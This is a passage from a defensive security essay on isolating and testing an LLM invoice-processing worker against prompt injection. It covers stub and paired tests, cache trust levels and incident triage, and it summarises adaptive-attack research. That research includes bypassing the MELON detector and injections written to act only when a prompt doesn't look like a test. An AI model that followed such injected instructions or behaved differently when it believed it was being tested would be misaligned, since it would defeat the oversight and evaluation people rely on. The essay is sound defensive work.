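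*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) recommends typed outputs, such as a fixed set of labels, instead of free text. A workflow that may add up to three labels from a list of ten has 176 possible outputs, or about 7.5 bits, and a developer can read every label in advance. A workflow that sorts issues could often do its job with labels alone, and its output would then be about as limited as an ingestion model's.

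The same study recommends giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it look up the text with a restricted command. This keeps the attacker's text out of the developer's instructions, but the agent still reads that text, so the change adds little protection if we assume that an injected model obeys the attacker completely.

### Caches that outlast a run

An agent that works on the same project every day benefits from notes about what it learned. GitHub's workflows can keep these notes in a cache, but instructions from a hostile issue on Monday could then reach Tuesday's run through the cache.

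The specification addresses this with four trust levels, from highest to lowest: `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved` and `none`. Each level has its own branch, a separate line of history in the version control system Git. Before a run starts, software copies in notes from higher levels but never from lower ones. The name under which GitHub stores the cache includes the level and a short fingerprint of the policy that sets what the agent may read. If someone changes the policy, the name changes, and old notes should no longer load. If the branches fail to merge, the run stops.

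These rules don't separate runs at the same level. If two strangers' issues both start runs at the level `none`, the first run can influence the second. Nearly all supplier emails would be at the same level, so the scheme would hardly help the invoice company. It should continue to delete everything after each email.

The draft also has two weak points. If a run finds no cache under its own name, the last fallback accepts any name that starts with `memory-`, which could include a cache from a lower level. GitHub added this fallback for older caches and intends to remove it. And if a cache has no Git history, the software imports its files at the `merged` level, even though nobody knows who wrote them. Importing them at the lowest level or discarding them would be safer.

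### Configurations that drift

The design depends on many settings that someone has to keep correct. GitHub calculates a fingerprint of each workflow's configuration when it builds the workflow and checks it again before the run. This detects changes made between the build and the run, but the check still passes if a developer raises a limit for a test, rebuilds the workflow and forgets to lower the limit again.

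Elsewhere on GitHub, many developers never add effective protection. In the study of workflow vulnerabilities, untrusted text could reach an agent in 881 workflows. Only 56 had their own effective guard, such as a check on who started the run, and 335 had one in a ready-made component they used, so at least 490 had neither. According to *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, many of the vulnerable workflows relied on a prompt telling the agent to ignore injections.

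The rules also change. GitHub published eight revisions of its specification in September 2026. Three of them, all on 12 September, set out who may choose the target when an agent adds or removes a label or updates an issue.

The current draft contradicts itself, perhaps because it has been revised so many times. In one passage, an empty list of permitted repositories means that no restriction applies. In another, the software must reject all changes to other repositories if no list exists. A programmer who follows the first passage will build a system that lets an injected agent write to other repositories when the second passage forbids it.

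The invoice company has fewer settings, but adding even one read tool creates new ones, such as the list of supplier domains and the rule on redirects. The company could keep these in a single file that needs a second person's approval to change, and prevent the worker from starting if its actual settings differ from the file.

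## Testing the isolation and responding to violations

The invoice company's worker won't start if its settings differ from the approved file. This check detects changes to the settings, but it doesn't show that the approved settings work. A firewall rule can cover the wrong network interface, or a read-only file system can contain an overlooked writable folder. To find such mistakes, someone has to attempt the forbidden effects and check whether they succeed.

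### Replacing the model with a stub

The company should start by testing with a stub, a small program that takes the model's place and deliberately attempts every forbidden effect. Sending hostile emails to the real model and finding no side effects wouldn't show that the isolation works, because the model may have ignored the emails. A well-trained model could pass that test even with the firewall switched off.

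Replacing the model with a stub tests only the code that handles the reply, because a model can only return text. The company needs a second stub that replaces the worker's own code and does what an attacker could do after taking over the PDF parser.

| Stub replaces | What it attempts | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | A payment request in the old handler's format | Failure value, and no payment code runs |
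| The model | Two amounts in one record, or a sentence after it | Failure value |
| The model | A refusal with a message in its free text | Failure value, and the message reaches no log |
| The worker | An outside connection, a domain lookup, a call to the cloud metadata service | All three fail, and the host records them |
| The worker | Reading environment variables and other folders | No keys and no other emails |
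| The worker | Writing a file, starting 1,000 processes, running forever | The write fails, the limits hold, and the parent stops it at 25 seconds |
| The worker | A second request to the proxy | The proxy refuses it |
| The worker | Text on the error stream and an unusual exit code | The same failure value as any other crash |

The company should also run both stubs once on a test machine without the isolation, where the attempts should succeed and show up in the recordings. Without this check, "no connection recorded" might only mean that the stub crashed early or that nobody had turned the recorder on.

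A stub covers only the behaviours its programmer wrote down. Dongol's proofs cover whole classes of model behaviour, but not models that react to the monitor's replies, so at least one stub should react to them. It could try to reach several internal addresses and choose the invoice amount according to the errors it gets. If an address in use gives a different error from an unused one, the stub can map part of the company's network and report the result in a valid record. Blocked connections should therefore all fail in the same way.

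Neither stub can test tools that run on the provider's servers. An engineer can check for those by inspecting the request the proxy sends, and then asking the real model to fetch a page from a server the company owns. A visit to the page proves that web fetch is on, but it could still be on if no visit occurs.

The stub tests take minutes, so the company can run them every day and after every change, much as GitHub tests its write job with forbidden operations. The company doesn't need statistics to interpret the results, because even one operation that unexpectedly succeeds is a fault to fix.

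### Comparing pairs of runs

Comparing pairs of runs can reveal effects that nobody thought to put in the stub. *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) contrasts this approach with the usual security test, which checks one run at a time for known error patterns. Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, so a test for it can treat any unexplained difference between them as a leak, whatever the cause.

The company can test a pair as follows:

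1. Make two copies of a real invoice email. Insert a hostile instruction in one and harmless text of the same length at the same place in the other.
2. Process both copies from the same snapshot of the system, with the same clock setting and the same random string in the proxy.
3. Compare the files, databases, connection attempts, log lines, provider requests and costs.
4. Process the harmless copy a second time, to see which differences occur anyway.

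The two texts need the same length because a longer email costs more and takes longer to process. The declared exceptions allow some differences, and the test checks that these stay within their limits. For example, the bill may differ by up to 400 output tokens. The company should disconnect the payment system during the test, since a different amount in the record would lead to a different payment. It should count wrong amounts separately, as accuracy failures.

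If the model ignores the hostile instruction, the two runs will probably look alike and the pair will test very little. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) met a similar problem in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, when they used random programs to look for flaws in designs for machines that track information flow. The way they generated the programs was critical, and their best methods found counterexamples for more than 45 bugs. The invoice company can avoid this problem by first running its pairs with a stub that obeys any instruction written in an agreed test format, then repeating them with the real model.

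A second kind of pair keeps the email fixed and changes the company's private data. *HyperGI* (2021) calls a set of such inputs a hypertest, and gives the example of a program that classifies triangles from two public sides, 3 and 4, and a secret third side. If the program answers "scalene", the third side is neither 3 nor 4, but a tester must run the program again with a different secret to see that the answer depends on it.

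For the ingestion step, the tester changes the supplier file and the other invoices between the two runs, then compares the requests that the proxy sends. Comparing the records would be unreliable because the model's replies vary at random. If the requests are identical byte for byte, the company's data can't have influenced the reply, unless the provider keeps some of that data.

### Looking for state left behind

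To find state that survives between emails, the company processes a harmless email, then a hostile one, then the same harmless email again. The two harmless runs should produce identical provider requests and leave identical files. Repeating the sequence with a harmless email in the middle shows which differences occur even without a hostile email. The company should also run the hostile and harmless emails at the same time, because two workers might share a temporary folder.

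A test that ends after five minutes will miss changes that happen later, such as a nightly script adding recent emails to the prompt as examples. The hostile email should therefore contain a random word that occurs nowhere else. A day later, an engineer searches the logs, databases, caches and new requests to the provider for that word, in plain text and in common encodings. It should appear only where the company deliberately stores the original email.

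### What to record, and where

An attacker who takes over the worker can falsify anything the worker writes about itself, so the recordings have to come from outside it.

| What to record | Where | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attempts, including refused ones and domain lookups | The host's firewall | Library traffic, remote images, an exploited parser |
| File and database differences | Snapshots before and after the run | Forgotten writable folders, leftover state |
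| Tool requests | The provider's full response, in tests only | A hosted tool that someone left on |
| Requests, tokens and cost per email | The proxy and the provider's bill | Hidden retries, long reasoning, hosted searches |

The recordings can contain text the attacker chose, such as the domain name in a refused lookup. Routine alerts should omit that text, as the log does, and the details should go in a restricted store.

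The recorder also needs to look for more than the control blocks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on a filter written in ordinary code. However, the filter blocked replies containing pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring looked for the same kind of match, so a secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The filter may well be good, but this experiment couldn't have detected that kind of leak. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

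### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose the company processes 3,000 ordinary emails with the real model and records no violation. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. At 10,000 emails a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean ten violations daily.

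| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound | Violations per day at 10,000 emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Repeating a test doesn't always add an independent run. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 emails processed 30 times each, and violations depend mainly on the email, the evidence is closer to that from 100 independent runs. The upper bound on the violation rate is then about 3%, or 295 violations a day.

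*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough a study's detection methods were whenever it reports zero events. If the company's recorders catch only half the violations, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The stub tests help because they show which effects the recorders miss.

The bound is useful for accidents, such as an unusual attachment that makes a library open a connection, because ordinary mail doesn't change in response to the company's tests. Ordinary mail also provides 10,000 more runs a day, so with the recorders on, three days without a violation are enough to lower the bound to 0.01%.

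### Attackers who adapt

An attacker chooses which emails to send. If one email in a billion gets through, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much the two situations can differ. They attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its own rules. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Each attack repeatedly proposed a text, scored the system's response, and used the score to improve the next text. Depending on the defence, the attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising attacks, or human attackers.

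Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The best of four injection detectors still let through 71% of attacks. In a competition, more than 500 participants collectively broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%.

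One of the defences, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call again, MELON flags the text as containing an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when it had no information about how the defence worked. With that information, it reached 95% by adding a sentence that told the model to ignore the injected instructions if it was only summarising. A hostile email can likewise include instructions that the model follows only when the prompt doesn't look like a test, so tests with the real model should use exactly the prompts and settings of the live system.

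Deep and colleagues' experiment shows that a long run without critical leaks can be misleading. Five defences that relied on prompts or on screening the input survived the first 250 attacks without a critical leak. All five later failed, after between 39 and 277 rounds of ten attacks, usually with little warning. The last to fail had gone about 2,760 attacks without a critical leak, at which point the formula for independent runs would have given an upper bound of 0.11% on its rate of critical leaks.

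Newer models resist better, but the result depends heavily on who is attacking. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents share notes and a leaderboard while they searched for a working injection. Each of the 100 scenarios had a harmless but irrelevant goal, such as making an assistant that was booking a tutor record someone's blood pressure. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt:

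| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At least 99% | 87% | 66% |

A company that tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attacker might have concluded that the model was practically immune. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so the deployed products may resist attacks better. The harmless goals probably also made the attacks easier, because the model had no dangerous request to recognise.

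Attackers don't necessarily need a frontier model. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter attack model on 100 examples from one dataset and report that leading defences remained vulnerable to it on 13 benchmarks. Almost every attempt against a strong defence fails, so their method gives the rare successes extra weight in training. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the number of successful attacks against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas.

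These attacks targeted models and detectors, whereas the ingestion step is already designed on the assumption that the model obeys the attacker. Its remaining weak points are in ordinary code, but the same reasoning applies there. If the parser handles three thousand ordinary PDFs safely, that is little evidence that it can withstand one built to exploit it.

The attackers in these studies could see whether an attempt had worked, or at least how the system responded. An attacker can learn little from this company's replies, because it sends suppliers the same acknowledgement whatever happens. But an attacker can still test attempts on their own computer with the same PDF library and send only the final version.

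Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, and that human testers should know all the details of the defence. The company could give a few skilled testers the worker's code and firewall rules and ask them to cause any recorded effect. If they fail, the company should report how long they tried and what they knew, rather than a percentage.

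### Responding to each class of violation

The company needs to decide in advance how it will respond to a violation, because an engineer who finds one at six in the evening will be under pressure to let that night's payments go out.

| Class | Output | Email | Alert | Pipeline | Earlier records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malformed output | Return the failure value | Send to a clerk | Daily count | Keep running | No action |
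| Blocked attempt | Discard, even if valid | Hold with its attachments | Same day | Keep running | Check those from similar emails |
| Completed effect | Discard, even if valid | Hold with its attachments | Immediately | Stop | Trace all that it may have affected |
| Effect that nobody was recording | Usually already released | Find and hold the emails that caused it | Immediately | Stop if it could leak data or alter records | Trace back to when the cause appeared |

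Discarding a valid record does little harm, since the company still has the email and a clerk can enter the invoice by hand. When the pipeline is stopped, no new worker starts, no payment goes out, and incoming emails wait in the mailbox.

How far to trace a violation depends on what the worker did. If it sent data to an outside server, the company has to find out what that worker could read, but the records from other emails are probably fine. If it changed something that later workers read, such as the file with the model's instructions, every later record is suspect.

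Suppose the company finds such a change at noon on Wednesday, and the last clean stub test was at midnight on Monday. About 15,000 records are suspect. After the repair, the company can reprocess the emails behind them and have ordinary code compare the old and new records. Clerks check only the records that differ, starting with payments due that night. This is practical only if each record includes its message number, its release time and the version of the worker that produced it. Daily stub tests also help, because each clean test limits how far back the company has to look.

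### Retries and error messages

Many programs call the model again when its reply is invalid. If an email can cause up to three retries, the number of calls can carry 2 bits of information. With a limit of 400 tokens per call, a bill that lists each call's token count could carry about 35 bits, compared with under 9 without retries. Retries also give an attack more chances to succeed. If an attack works in 1% of calls and otherwise makes the model refuse, four calls raise its chance of success to nearly 4%.

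The company should retry only once, and only when the provider is unavailable and has returned no output. The proxy can resend the same request itself within the worker's 25 seconds. Refusals, cut-off replies and invalid records should go to a clerk without a retry. This will send some harmless emails to clerks, because a second attempt would often have succeeded.

Some libraries add the invalid reply and an error message to the next prompt so that the model can correct itself. The second call then starts with text the attacker may have written and a hint about which check failed. *SPA* avoids the same problem by not replanning after a failure. The risk is smaller for an isolated step, since the attacker could have put that text in the email anyway, but the call no longer has a fresh context.

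Error messages should come from a fixed list. The company's log has room for four codes, which could stand for a valid record, a refusal, a missing or cut-off reply, and an invalid reply. An engineer who needs to read the model's reply can run the held email through the model again on a test machine.

### False alarms and attacks on the alarm

Most alarms will probably have harmless causes, such as routine network traffic from a software library. A model may also refuse to process an invoice for laboratory chemicals because it mentions dangerous substances, and a reply can be cut off because the provider is slow.

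If library traffic causes 50 alerts a day and real attacks cause two, staff will soon stop reading the alerts. Allowing the library's connections would reduce the alerts but also open a route out of the worker. The company should keep the firewall rule and either switch off the feature that causes the traffic or replace the library. A paired run shows whether the traffic also occurs with a harmless email.

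An attacker can also cause alarms deliberately. If every blocked attempt stopped the pipeline, one email a day could prevent the company from paying any of its suppliers. Dongol gives a smaller example of the same danger, in which an injected message uses up a user's approval for a genuine reply and the monitor then blocks that reply.

A blocked attempt should therefore affect only the email that caused it. If an attempt succeeds, all processing has to stop, but an attacker can trigger that shutdown only if the isolation has already failed. Holding all mail from a supplier after a violation is also risky, because a competitor could delay payments to the supplier by forging its address. The company should hold a supplier's mail only when the mail server has authenticated the sender.

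An attacker can also target the clerks by sending many emails that fail. If 2,000 emails fail and each takes a clerk two minutes to check, checking them all takes about 67 hours. Failed emails from unknown senders should go into a separate queue with a daily limit, so that known suppliers don't wait behind them. Some genuine new suppliers will get stuck in that queue, so someone has to look through it regularly.

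### One day's triage

The following figures are invented to show how a day might go. The company processes 10,000 emails and logs these results:

| Result | Emails | What the engineer finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid record, no blocked attempt | 9,874 | Nothing to investigate |
| Refusal | 61 | 52 are from a supplier of laboratory chemicals |
| Missing or cut-off reply | 9 | 7 are from one unauthenticated address |
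| Invalid reply | 42 | 30 are invoices in Swiss francs, and 3 contain payment requests |
| Blocked connection to an update server | 11 | All used a library version installed the night before |
| Other blocked connection | 3 | 2 were remote images, and 1 has no obvious cause |

The engineer starts with the blocked connections. In a paired run, the new library contacts the update server whether or not the email is hostile. She switches off the update check, discards the first records from the 11 emails, and processes the emails again. The requests for the two remote images came from a converter that should never load them, so she corrects its settings and sends both emails to a clerk.

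The last connection is more worrying because it came from the PDF parser and its destination appears nowhere in the email. The model has no tools, so a prompt injection alone can't explain the connection, and the file may have exploited a bug in the parser. She holds the email and searches for others with the same attachment. She finds two from the previous day, both of which produced valid records. One record is already with a clerk because it matched no purchase order. The other matched a delivered order and is due for payment that night, so she blocks the payment until a clerk has compared the record with the original invoice.

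Nothing executed the three payment requests, so they count as malformed output. But they suggest that someone is trying injections, so the engineer keeps those emails as examples for the next round of tests. The seven emails from the unauthenticated address, which told the model to write a very long story, go into the queue for unknown senders.

No effect was completed, so the pipeline keeps running. Apart from the 11 emails she processed again, 115 need a person's attention. Handling them at two minutes each takes just under four hours, nearly half of it on the chemical supplier's invoices. The company could try a different model for that supplier's emails, after running the same stub and paired tests on the new setup.
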